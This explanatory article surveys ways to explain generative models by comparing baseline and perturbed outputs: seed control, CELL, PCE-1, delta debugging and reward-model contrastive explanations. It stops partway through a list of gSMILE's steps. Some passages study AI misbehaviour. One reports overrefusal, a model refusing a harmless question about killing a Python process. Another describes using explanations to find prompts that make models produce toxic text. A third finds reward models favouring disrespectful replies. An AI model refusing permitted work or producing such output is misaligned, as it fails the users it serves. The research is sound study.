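# Explaining generative models by comparing a baseline output with a perturbed output

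## What it means to explain an output by comparing it with an altered one

A generative model is a machine-learning system that trains on existing items, such as texts, images or molecules, and produces new ones. To find out why it produced a particular output, people can run the model, change one thing, run it again and compare the results. The output before the change is called the baseline output, and the output after it is called the perturbed output. The change itself, called the perturbation, can be a different word in the prompt (the text a user types in), a different value for some internal part, or an edit to the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The two outputs shown together as an explanation are called a contrast pair.

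Comparing a baseline output with an altered one follows the logic of a controlled experiment. If two runs differed in only one respect, that respect accounts for any difference between the outputs. This condition is hard to meet with generative models, mostly because they use random numbers, but there is good reason to try. Schneider (2024) argues in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* that the need for explanations has grown because ordinary users now steer these systems with prompts and have to check answers that can be fluent but false.

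### How generators turn random numbers into outputs

A probabilistic generative model represents a distribution p(x) over possible outputs x, or p(x | c) when given a prompt or label c. It produces an output by drawing a sample from that distribution, which requires random numbers, called the sampling noise. A seed is the integer that starts the computer's random-number generator, so the same seed gives the same noise on the same software. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares the main families of model by where the randomness enters, which is the useful comparison for contrast pairs.

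A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

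A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks: an encoder that compresses each training example into a latent code, which is a short list of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the example from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard bell-curve distribution, so we can generate something new by drawing a random code from that distribution and decoding it. A plain autoencoder is trained without this push, so we don't know which distribution to draw its codes from.

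In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns a random vector directly into an output. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and its judgements train the generator. Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate* that the discriminator plays no part after training. The starting vector is the only source of randomness, so the same vector always gives the same output.

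Diffusion models generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time over many steps. In training, known amounts of noise are mixed into real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. Generation uses the network's predictions to remove noise, with the prompt guiding each step. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way, while others follow a fixed path once the starting noise is set. Many image systems combine a diffusion model, which generates a latent code, with a decoder from another model family, which turns the code into a picture.

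Despite these differences, we can often write an output as G(q, ε), a fixed function G of the prompt q and the noise ε. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) shows how this works even for language models. Adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score, then taking the token with the highest total, gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Changing q while keeping ε fixed therefore makes sense for text as well as images.

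### Explaining with examples

Contrast pairs are a form of example-based explanation, in which the explanation is itself a piece of data rather than a formula or a heat map. Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys the main kinds.

A counterfactual example is the nearest input that gets a different answer. For a classifier h and an input x₀, it is the x that minimises the distance to x₀ subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀). In the standard illustration, a bank refused you a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted you on £45,000. A semi-factual is the farthest input that still gets the same answer. It supports statements such as "even if you had earned £40,000, the bank would have refused".

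Counterfactuals supply contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this output rather than that one?" The answer depends on which alternative output is considered. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of how a language model might continue the prompt "Amanda was respected by some". The word "some" makes "waitresses" more likely than "waitress", while "respected" is the main reason "waitress" is more likely than "pictures".

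Prototypes are examples chosen because they represent a group well, and researchers often show them alongside "criticisms", the items that the prototypes represent badly. Influential training examples are the ones whose removal from the training data would most change the model. The direct way to find them is to retrain the model without each example in turn. This takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Poché and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how far to trust those estimates for deep networks. Work on the problem has since moved to generators. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), for instance, deals with diffusion models.

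### What changes when the thing to explain is a generator

The loan example works because the answer can flip, but a paragraph or a picture has no opposite. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) describes the problem as having "no class prediction to explain" and replaces the missing label with a scoring function, a rule or classifier that turns one or more outputs into a number. Its scoring function takes the original prompt, the original response and the new response, and returns, for example, how strongly the new response contradicts the original one. If the model being explained were a classifier, the label of the altered input would be enough.

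Outputs are also large and have many parts. Two pictures can differ in subject, lighting and layout at once, and someone has to decide which of those differences needs explaining.

Of the obstacles that Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) identify in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, the most awkward is variation between runs. Running the same prompt again may produce the change that the perturbation was meant to cause. Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably help. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the language model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Servers process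 requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, the total depends on that order, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. Anyone who builds contrast pairs through a commercial service should expect some differences that no perturbation caused.

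The literature uses confusingly similar names for a separate task, in which a generative model helps explain a classifier. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) use a diffusion model to generate realistic counterfactual images, but the system they explain is an image classifier. Even a convincing image doesn't explain why the diffusion model produced that particular image. Goethals and colleagues reverse these roles in their work on toxic text, where they explain the language model and use a toxicity classifier to supply the score.

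### Five choices and one fisherman

Every method of this kind requires choosing what to change, what to hold fixed, how to measure the difference, which examples to show and what to conclude. Suppose someone gives a text-to-image model the prompt "an old fisherman mending a net on a pier" and gets a white-bearded man on the left of the frame. Did the word "old" produce the white beard, or does the model draw fishermen that way regardless? The obvious test is to delete the word.

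Even this requires a decision about what to change. Deleting "old" from "an old fisherman mending a net on a pier" leaves good English once "an" becomes "a", but deleting "fisherman" leaves "an old mending a net on a pier". A strange image might then reflect the broken sentence more than the missing word. *DiffusionPID* (2024) runs this risk when it removes "desk" from "The desk was a sturdy table perfect for working" to see whether the word was redundant, which leaves a prompt beginning "The was a sturdy table". Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, avoid the problem by adding, removing or replacing one concept at a time and then repairing the sentence around it. When they replace "man" with "woman", they also change "his son" to "her son", so the prompts differ by more than one word.

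What to hold fixed includes the rest of the prompt, the model version, the sampler and, above all, the seed. Suppose a program estimates the age of the man in each picture, and suppose it gives these invented figures:

| Prompt | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| With "old" | 71 | 52 |
| Without "old" | 60 | 38 |

Two outputs in the same column form a same-noise pair, meaning they come from the same random numbers. In these pairs, deleting "old" makes the man 11 years younger with seed A and 14 years younger with seed B. Changing the seed along with the word mixes their effects. Going from "old" with seed A to no "old" with seed B makes the man 33 years younger, but 19 of those years are due to the seed. Going from "old" with seed B to no "old" with seed A makes him eight years older, so an experimenter who ignored the seed change would wrongly conclude that deleting "old" makes people older.

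Real seeds have effects of this size. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), researchers asked the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of a given kind against a given background. Seed 50 produced 14 correct images out of 16, while seed 23 produced three. Someone who ran the baseline prompt on seed 50 and the altered prompt on seed 23 would probably blame the prompt for failures caused by the seed. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports that seeds made almost no difference to its results, but it averaged those results over more than a thousand prompts, which cancels out seed effects that would remain in a single contrast pair.

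Keeping the seed removes one source of difference between the two images, but changing a word in the prompt can still alter parts of the image that the word does not describe. The evidence on how much else changes is mixed. For *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), researchers generated about 46 million images from 1,024 seeds with two models. They found that an object's position, size and depth depended largely on the seed and stayed much the same when they altered an adjective in a short prompt. A classifier could identify the seed from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Yet *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes fixing the randomness and editing the prompt as a simple but unsuccessful way to edit an image, because the new image had a completely different structure and composition. Both findings can be true, because an object's position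 can stay much the same on average across hundreds of simple prompts while the layout of one particular scene changes.

The age estimate is one possible measure of the difference, but a narrow one, since it would miss a vanished pier. Counting changed pixels would catch the pier, but a slight change in the sky would count for more than the beard. Kalibhat and colleagues use an automatic rater that returns only 1 or 0, for example for whether the image matches the prompt. If such a rater checked whether the man is old, it might return 1 at both 71 and 60, and so record no effect.

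The experimenter also has to choose which examples to show. Suppose that removing "old" from the prompt makes the man look younger in 13 of 20 seeds, about the same in five and older in two. Printing only the most dramatic pair, in which an old man with a white beard becomes a teenager, would give a false impression even though the pair is genuine. It would be fairer to show a typical pair with the counts beside it. Adding one of the five pairs that stayed about the same would also help, since it works as a semi-factual, showing that the man is old even without the word. Methods that search for a perturbation make the problem worse, because they try many changes and keep the one with the highest score, so their examples are extreme by design.

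The table supports only the claim that deleting "old" made the man look younger with these two seeds on this model. A claim about what "old" usually does needs many seeds, and probably other prompts too. The man still looks 60 after the deletion, which suggests that "fisherman" also makes him look older, but testing that requires another perturbation, such as replacing "fisherman" with "man".

If deleting a word leaves the picture unchanged, the word was redundant in that prompt, but this does not show that the model ignores the word. If the prompt had read "an old, white-haired fisherman", deleting either description might change nothing, because the other would be enough to produce the same picture. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that removing features in this way treats them as independent when they are often correlated.

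Kalibhat and colleagues draw much broader conclusions from many edits across many prompts. They infer that OpenAI's GPT-Image relies on the grammatical structure of a prompt, while Google's Imagen 4 prioritizes the coherence of the scene. They also turn their findings into written strategies for editing prompts, and edits that follow these strategies reach their goal 1.86 times as often, on average, as edits made without them. This is decent evidence that the strategies predict which edits will work, but weaker evidence for the account of why they work, because a rule can predict an outcome without identifying its cause. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the behaviour, and a contrast pair can look convincing without providing a faithful explanation.

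## Searching for the smallest prompt change that changes the output

In the fisherman example, a person decided to delete "old". Nobody can try every deletion by hand, because a 20-word prompt has 20 single words to delete, 190 pairs and just over a million combinations in all. Researchers have written programs that search for small prompt changes that produce a different kind of output. These programs usually treat the model as a black box, meaning they send it prompts and collect the responses without using anything inside it.

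### How CELL edits a prompt

Luss and colleagues, who work at IBM, call their method CELL. It is an attempt to solve this problem:

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is an altered prompt, and LLM(x) is the model's response to x. f measures how much x differs from x₀, g is the scoring function, and δ is the score at which the new response counts as different enough. The ideal explanation is the prompt closest to x₀ whose response scores at least δ.

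CELL cannot try every possible prompt, so it makes only one kind of edit. It splits the prompt into substrings of one, two or three consecutive words, masks one substring, and has another language model, T5-large, fill the gap. This mask-and-infill step should keep the altered prompts readable, because T5 chooses text that fits the surrounding words. The distance f is the number of times CELL has applied the step. In one published example, Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, gives the opposite answer when "right-wing conservatism" becomes "conservatism".

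Luss and colleagues provide three scoring functions. The contradiction score uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text contradicts another. The score is p₂ − p₁, where p₂ is the probability that the new response contradicts the original response, and p₁ is the probability that the original response contradicts itself, which should be close to zero. The preference score uses a model that predicts which of two responses people would find more helpful, and it is high when the new response is less helpful than the original. The third score, for summaries, is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b), where a is the overlap in wording between the two prompts and b is the overlap between the two summaries. It is highest when similar prompts lead to very different summaries.

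m-CELL, the greedy one of the two search algorithms, takes a prompt of n substrings and makes n altered prompts, each with a different substring replaced. If the best response scores at least δ, the search ends. Otherwise, m-CELL keeps the best-scoring prompt and repeats the process on the n − 1 substrings it has not yet replaced. In the worst case, this takes n(n + 1)/2 responses, which is 210 for a prompt of 20 substrings and about 45,000 for a document of 300. Oddly, after the first round, the published pseudocode compares each new response with the response to the already edited prompt instead of the original response, so the original and final responses may not contradict each other.

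The other algorithm, CELL itself, works within a budget of B responses. It first makes several "seeds", which are prompts with one substring replaced, and tries a few more edits of each. It keeps the best results, half as many as there were seeds, and tries more edits of each. With a budget of 100, for example, the formulas (taking natural logarithms) give four seeds and two edits of each, then five edits of each of the best two, for 18 responses in the first round. In later rounds, some seeds come from the original prompt and others from already edited prompts. If the budget runs out before any score reaches δ, CELL returns its best prompt.

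Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest change. m-CELL never undoes an edit, so a word replaced in the first round stays replaced even if a later edit alone would have been enough. CELL scores only the edits of its seeds, not the seeds themselves. Every prompt it scores has therefore gone through mask-and-infill at least twice, so it can miss a one-word change that would have worked.

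### How good are CELL's contrast pairs?

Luss and colleagues tested the algorithms on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. They used 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a dataset for studying the ethics of chatbots, and 500 documents from XSum, a summarization dataset. As a baseline method, they asked the smaller Llama to edit each prompt as little as possible so that it would produce a contradictory response, and then ran the edited prompt. This table gives the percentage of responses from the smaller model that contradicted the original:

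| Temperature | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELL | 75.2 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Asking a model to edit the prompt | 13.2 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 15.0 |

A separate language model, Prometheus 2, judged which edited prompt was closer in meaning to the original. It chose CELL's prompt in 51 to 61% of cases, depending on the temperature, and the baseline's in 36 to 48%.

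The gap in contradictions is less impressive than it looks. The paper names only one NLI classifier, so the same one apparently guided CELL's search and judged the results. A search that tries many prompts will tend to find the classifier's mistakes along with real contradictions, and both would count as successes. CELL also had many attempts at each prompt, while the baseline had one.

When CELL searched for contradictions, the preference model, whose score the search did not optimise, still rated the original responses higher than the new ones, by 0.20 to 0.23 on average. This is some evidence that the responses differ in a way a second model can detect. However, the lower ratings need not reflect a contradiction, since an answer to an altered question will often be less helpful to someone who asked the original one.

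In another test on the same 500 prompts, CELL found a sufficiently contradictory response for 58 to 79% of them, depending on the model and the length of the substrings. The highest figure for the smaller Llama was 71%, below all of CELL's figures in the table, and the paper does not explain why. The edits changed the equivalent of 19 to 32% of the words. When a third of a prompt has changed, it is hard to attribute the new response to any particular word. Less helpful responses were easier to find. CELL succeeded for 88 to 95% of prompts, with edits of 16 to 29%. m-CELL usually made slightly smaller edits but succeeded less often. On the XSum documents, the number of responses CELL needed levelled off as the documents grew longer, while m-CELL scaled poorly even with a two-minute limit on each explanation.

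The table also shows that CELL's success rises with temperature while the baseline's stays flat. Responses vary more between runs at high temperatures, so sampling noise may explain part of the rise. If rerunning an unchanged prompt gave a contradictory response 2% of the time, 50 reruns would include at least one contradiction 64% of the time. CELL keeps the highest-scoring of many responses, so it would benefit from this variation far more than a baseline that gets only one. Still, CELL reached 75% at temperature 0.25, where responses vary much less, so noise probably doesn't explain most of its contrasts.

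The obvious control is to rerun the unchanged prompt as often as CELL runs altered ones and count the contradictions, but Luss and colleagues do not report doing this. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes such a control for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. To test whether one action made an agent fail, it replaces the action, lets the agent continue, and compares the outcome with a "paired placebo", in which the agent repeats its original action and continues with fresh random samples. Researchers can also reduce the problem with same-noise pairs.

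The choice of model may have made the baseline look especially weak. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. Within two model families, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. A larger editor might have done much better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the study's tasks were classifying film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where there is a specific answer to aim for.

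Larger models may not do better at every task of this kind. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models for the smallest change that would alter their own prediction, and found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. On income data, 97% of the models' suggestions worked when the change could be any size, but only 36% worked when the researchers asked for a minimal change. A search program has the advantage of running each suggestion and discarding those that fail.

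Luss and colleagues also apply CELL to conversations, where it edits the chatbot's earlier messages. In one example, a chatbot responds urgently to a user whose roommate is in danger. After CELL edits the chatbot's previous message, the next response is less urgent. They conclude that the original urgency came from the statement that the roommate was self-harming. This is plausible, but a single contrast pair with no reruns is weak evidence.

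### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals and colleagues take account of randomness in their definition of an explanation. They identify four obstacles to using ordinary counterfactual explanations on a generator:

1. The output is a whole text, with no single decision to reverse.
2. Most existing methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, which ignores the structure of language.
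3. Someone who removes part of a prompt has to decide what, if anything, to put in its place.
4. The output can change from one run to the next, even when the prompt does not.

They deal with the fourth obstacle by generating many outputs from each prompt and combining the scores into one number, such as the average sentiment or the proportion of toxic texts. Call this number F(S) for a prompt S, and let τ be a threshold that the user chooses. When F(S) is above τ, a set E of words, sentences or other elements of the prompt is a prompt-counterfactual explanation (PCE) if removing E brings the number down to τ or below and removing only part of E does not.

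This last condition makes the set irreducible, which is what "minimal" means here, but an irreducible set need not be the smallest one. Suppose that removing "furious" makes a story's sentiment positive, and that removing "storm" and "wreck" together does too, but removing either of those two alone does not. Then {"furious"} and {"storm", "wreck"} are both valid explanations, even though one is twice as large. A prompt can have several explanations, and none of them is the sole cause of the output.

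The algorithm, PCE-1, looks for such sets in five steps:

1. It generates a batch of outputs from the original prompt and computes F(S). If the result does not exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain and the algorithm stops.
2. It masks one element at a time by replacing it with underscores, generates a new batch and records the new score.
3. It sorts the elements by score. Any element whose removal was enough on its own becomes an explanation.
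4. It combines the remaining elements into pairs, then into larger sets, starting with those whose members had the most effect individually. When a set works, PCE-1 records it and discards every larger set that contains it.
5. It stops when it has the requested number of explanations or runs out of time.

Goethals and colleagues used batches of 10 outputs (100 for toxicity) and limited the search to five explanations and 60 seconds per prompt. With batches of 10, a 12-word prompt needs 130 outputs for the first two steps, and testing all 66 pairs of words would take another 660. Limiting the number of outputs is one reason to keep batches small, though small batches can produce false explanations by chance.

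The paper illustrates the definition with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 was given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and each story was scored for sentiment. Most stories were negative but some were positive, so it would be wrong to claim that removing "horrible" turns a negative story into a positive one. But the average score was below zero, and it rose above zero for another 100 stories generated without "horrible". The word is therefore an explanation if the user has asked for positive sentiment on average.

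GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories without the word. A user who wanted very negative stories to be rare might have found a different explanation or none. The same 200 stories can support different explanations, depending on what the user asks for.

### Politics, toxicity and sentiment

For their case studies, Goethals and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI.

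In the political study, the models continued news headlines into articles, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. The study used headlines that usually led to right-leaning articles, and searched for words whose removal brought the proportion down to half or less. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, eight of ten articles from each model were right-leaning. Masking "RFK" cut this to three for Llama, and masking "Trump" cut it to zero for OLMo.

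Some explanations are much harder to believe. Masking "to" in the same headline cut OLMo's right-leaning articles from eight to one. For a headline about Israel urging Palestinians to leave Rafah, PCE-1 found only one explanation for Llama, the word "in"; masking it cut the count from eight to zero. Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. It seems more likely that the underscore changed the kind of text the model wrote, perhaps because a headline with a gap looks like a language exercise. If so, masking "in" did reduce the count, but it would be wrong to conclude that "in" made the original articles right-leaning.

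Goethals and colleagues also tested whether their explanations apply to new headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most disproportionately in explanations and found 100 unused headlines containing many of them. OLMo's articles were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for 100 random ones. This shows that the words help predict the model's behaviour, but the difference may be due to the stories' topics, which words such as "Netanyahu" also indicate.

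When the 20 words were replaced with synonyms in the same headlines, the proportion fell to 31.4%. This is better evidence that wording matters, because the events in the headlines stayed the same. A comparison that replaced an equal number of other words would make the evidence stronger still.

The toxicity study started with 1,000 prompts, most of which never led to toxic text. It selected the prompts that did so most often and searched for words whose removal reduced the rate to 5% or less. For example, OLMo produced toxic text in 24 of 100 continuations of "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a". Masking "forcing" reduced this to one, but masking "for" reduced it to zero, and masking the final "a" reduced it to four. The prompt stops just before the important noun, so masking almost any word near the end can change how the sentence continues.

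For Llama, PCE-1 found an average of 5.00 explanations per toxic prompt, averaging 1.08 words each. The limit was five, so practically every prompt reached it. When removing any one of at least five different words prevents toxicity, we learn more about how easily the behaviour disappears than about which word caused it.

Goethals and colleagues suggest that explanations could help people who look for prompts that make a model misbehave. They had GPT-4o mini write new prompts around five randomly chosen words. When the words came from explanations, 3.0% of OLMo's outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3% when the words came from the full toxic prompts and 0.6% for the original dataset. The gap between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be due to chance, given standard deviations of 16 and 14 percentage points over 100 samples.

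The sentiment study masked sentences instead of words because the prompts were long. One prompt was an argument about rights rewritten as an argument about owning dogs. Two of its sentences called interference with dog ownership and coercion against dogs immoral. Masking them reduced the average negative sentiment of Llama's continuations from 0.96 to 0.00.

GPT-4o mini then paraphrased sentences in a set of prompts. Paraphrasing the sentences that PCE-1 had identified reduced OLMo's average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so most of the improvement occurred without using the explanations to choose sentences. This may be partly because nearly a third of the random sentences were also in an explanation. GPT-4o mini may also make whatever it paraphrases more positive.

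For some prompts, the algorithm finds no explanation. For example, all ten of Llama's articles about Tesla laying off staff were right-leaning, and PCE-1 returned no explanation. This can happen because the model behaves the same way whatever the wording, or because the search ran out of time.

### What to put in the gap

The strange results for "in" and "to" show how much depends on what replaces a word. In the dog-story example Goethals and colleagues deleted "horrible", while in the case studies they used underscores. CELL would have asked T5 for another word, and a paraphrase would have kept the meaning. Each of these choices asks a different question:

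| Change | New prompt | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Create a _ short story about a dog | The effect of "horrible" compared with a visible gap |
| Delete | Create a short story about a dog | The effect of mentioning the quality at all |
| Infill | Create a funny short story about a dog | The effect of "horrible" compared with "funny" |
| Paraphrase | Create a dreadful short story about a dog | The effect of the exact word when the meaning stays similar |

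Suppose a model responds to the meaning of "horrible" and not to the word itself. Deleting the word will improve the average sentiment, but replacing it with "dreadful" will not, so deletion will produce an explanation and substitution won't. Both results are correct. Deletion is the better test of whether the request for something horrible mattered. A synonym is better when we suspect that a model reacts to a particular word, as in the political study, because it keeps the meaning of the request the same.

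Masking keeps the word's place in the sentence and signals that something is missing, which avoids some of the broken grammar that deletion can leave. But people rarely put underscores in ordinary prompts, and the model may react to them. Goethals and colleagues also got comparable results with the special mask tokens built into some systems, though this doesn't test whether a visible gap of any kind affects the output. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* instead uses a meaningless space token, which is less conspicuous but can still leave an incomplete sentence.

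Infilling usually gives the most natural prompts, but it adds new content. If T5 replaces "horrible" with "funny", the story may become positive because "funny" was added, not because "horrible" was removed. If T5 inserts "scary" instead, the sentiment may hardly change, and the search will move on to another word. CELL makes this problem worse by favouring the replacement with the highest score. One remedy is to fill the same gap with several words and report the average effect alongside the most dramatic example.

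The instructions around the edited text also matter. *XGRAG* (2026) explains answers that a model writes using information retrieved from a database. Because a long answer can hide the effect of one small change, *XGRAG* replaces the standard instructions with stricter ones that require concise answers based only on the supplied information. This makes differences easier to see, but the explanations then apply to the model under the stricter instructions, which may not be how people normally use it.

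### Finding words that are enough on their own

PCE-1 searches for the words that the output depends on. We can also search for words that would produce the behaviour by themselves. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study overrefusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request because it looks dangerous. In one example, a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" The program identifies "kill" as the trigger. When it changes "kill" to "terminate", the model answers.

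The search uses delta debugging, a technique programmers developed to find the part of an input that makes software fail. The program splits the prompt into pieces, checks whether a smaller piece still causes a refusal, and discards the rest if it does. It stops when the remaining fragment is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one part would end the refusal.

A fragment that is enough to cause a refusal may not be necessary for it. If a prompt contains both "kill" and "attack", and either would trigger a refusal, delta debugging can return "kill" even though deleting it from the full prompt would not prevent the refusal. PCE-1 would have to remove both words. Replacing "kill" with "terminate" in the Python question is a useful extra test because it shows that the original refusal depended on "kill".

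*SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the instructions that tell AI agents when to use a skill, states the assumption that the test is monotone. Here, this means that adding text to a fragment that causes a refusal never stops the refusal. Language models can violate this assumption, since "kill" may look threatening by itself but harmless in a question about software. A 1-minimal fragment might then contain a smaller fragment that also causes a refusal but that the search never tested. In that case, the larger fragment would not be irreducible as Goethals and colleagues require.

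Zhou and colleagues report that rewriting the fragments this method identifies reduced overrefusal by an average of 69% on existing benchmarks, across six models. On OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that look harmful, rewriting the whole prompt fixed more refusals than rewriting only the fragments, but strayed further from the original meaning. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to reduce the number of worked examples in a prompt.

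### Explaining the models that grade responses

CELL's preference score comes from a model that predicts which response people would prefer. Developers use similar models, called reward models, to train chatbots. Given a prompt x and a response y, a reward model outputs a score r(x, y), and training pushes the chatbot towards responses with higher scores. If the reward model scores responses higher for some strange feature, the chatbot may learn to produce that feature.

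Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain these preferences by changing the responses and leaving the prompt alone. They start with two responses and call the one with the higher reward "chosen" and the other "rejected". GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picks out the words in each response that relate to an attribute such as helpfulness, harmlessness or clarity. It then rewrites the chosen response to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected response to be better. A rewrite that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semi-factual. With 15 attributes, each response has 15 rewrites.

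Giving GPT-4o a direction makes finding counterfactuals for both responses much more likely. For conversations about harmful requests, Jiang and colleagues found both in 69% of comparisons, while two methods without directions found both in 26% and 22%. For conversations about helpfulness, the figures were 80%, 13% and 21%. The other two methods could often make the chosen response worse but rarely improved the rejected one enough. On a third dataset, with much longer responses, Jiang and colleagues' rate was only 33%.

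They then counted how often each attribute reversed a preference. Of the three reward models they compared, only one was trained on the data about harmful requests. On those conversations, its preferences were especially sensitive to harmlessness and to whether the response avoided answering. This is a good check on the method because the researchers knew from the training data which model should stand out.

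To choose examples, Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by their effect in each comparison and looked for the comparison whose ranking best matched the reward model's overall pattern. This is more informative than choosing the most surprising pair. In one example, a request about the owner of a phone number, two reward models preferred a response that withheld private information to one that tried to identify the owner. For one model, five of the rewrites that lowered the reward most, including those for relevance and assertiveness, reversed the preference. For the model trained on harmful requests, only the rewrites for sensitivity and informativeness reversed it. The original preferences alone would not have revealed this difference, because they were identical.

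The method also uncovered some bad preferences. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, the reward model trained on harmful requests gave a higher reward to the chosen response after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour in two reward models with 8 billion parameters. The reason is less certain, because GPT-4o may change other attributes besides the one it was asked to change. A disrespectful rewrite may also be more forceful or condemn dog fighting more strongly, which could explain the higher reward.

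## Measuring how far outputs moved and whether chance explains it

Searches such as CELL and PCE-1 stop when a score crosses a threshold. The score depends partly on how the researchers measure the outputs and partly on chance, because another batch of outputs from the same prompt would get a different score.

### What the common measures miss

The simplest way to compare two images is pixel by pixel. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between matching pixels. Researchers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) for images with pixel values from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means more similar images. If every pixel in the fisherman picture becomes 10 levels brighter, the MSE is 100, though most people would overlook the change. The MSE is also 100 if only the beard changes, by 100 levels over 1% of the frame, which most people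 would notice.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For matching windows x and y, it is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Brightening the whole picture slightly hardly affects this score. But the final figure is an average over all the windows, so a new beard in 1% of them hardly affects it either. Moving the man slightly to the left can lower it a lot, because the windows no longer line up.

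Embedding distance handles movement better. An embedding model turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and items with similar content get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. This comparison misses any difference the embeddings don't capture. For example, two medical answers that differ only in whether they recommend 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug may have almost identical embeddings.

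A distance also has no direction, so an image of the same man aged and an image of a different man can be equally far from the original. Mirzaei, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Your Steps*, therefore used two scores from the embedding model CLIP to evaluate image edits. One measures how similar the edited image is to the original, and the other measures whether the image changed in the same direction as its caption. When they restricted edits to a smaller area, the edited image stayed closer to the original, but the edits failed when the area was too small, so high similarity can mean either a precise edit or no edit.

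Mirzaei and colleagues also measure change before the model produces a finished image. They add noise to a picture and have InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images, predict that noise twice. One prediction uses an instruction such as "make him old" and the other uses an empty instruction. The absolute difference between the predictions forms a "relevance map" of where the instruction matters. Both predictions start from the same noisy picture, so sampling noise doesn't cause the difference. However, the map covers only one noise level, and it shows where the picture is likely to change but not how it will change.

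BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that two texts share. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation but share only three of their five words. "Take the tablets" and "Do not take the tablets" share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

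A classifier score is as narrow as the age estimate in the fisherman example, and the classifier may have its own biases. Yes-or-no scores also hide small changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, which a count of changed answers would miss.

### How gSMILE scores each word

Unlike PCE-1, gSMILE gives every word in the prompt an importance score. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, adapted it from LIME, a well-known method that explains a classifier by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around one input. gSMILE works in six steps:

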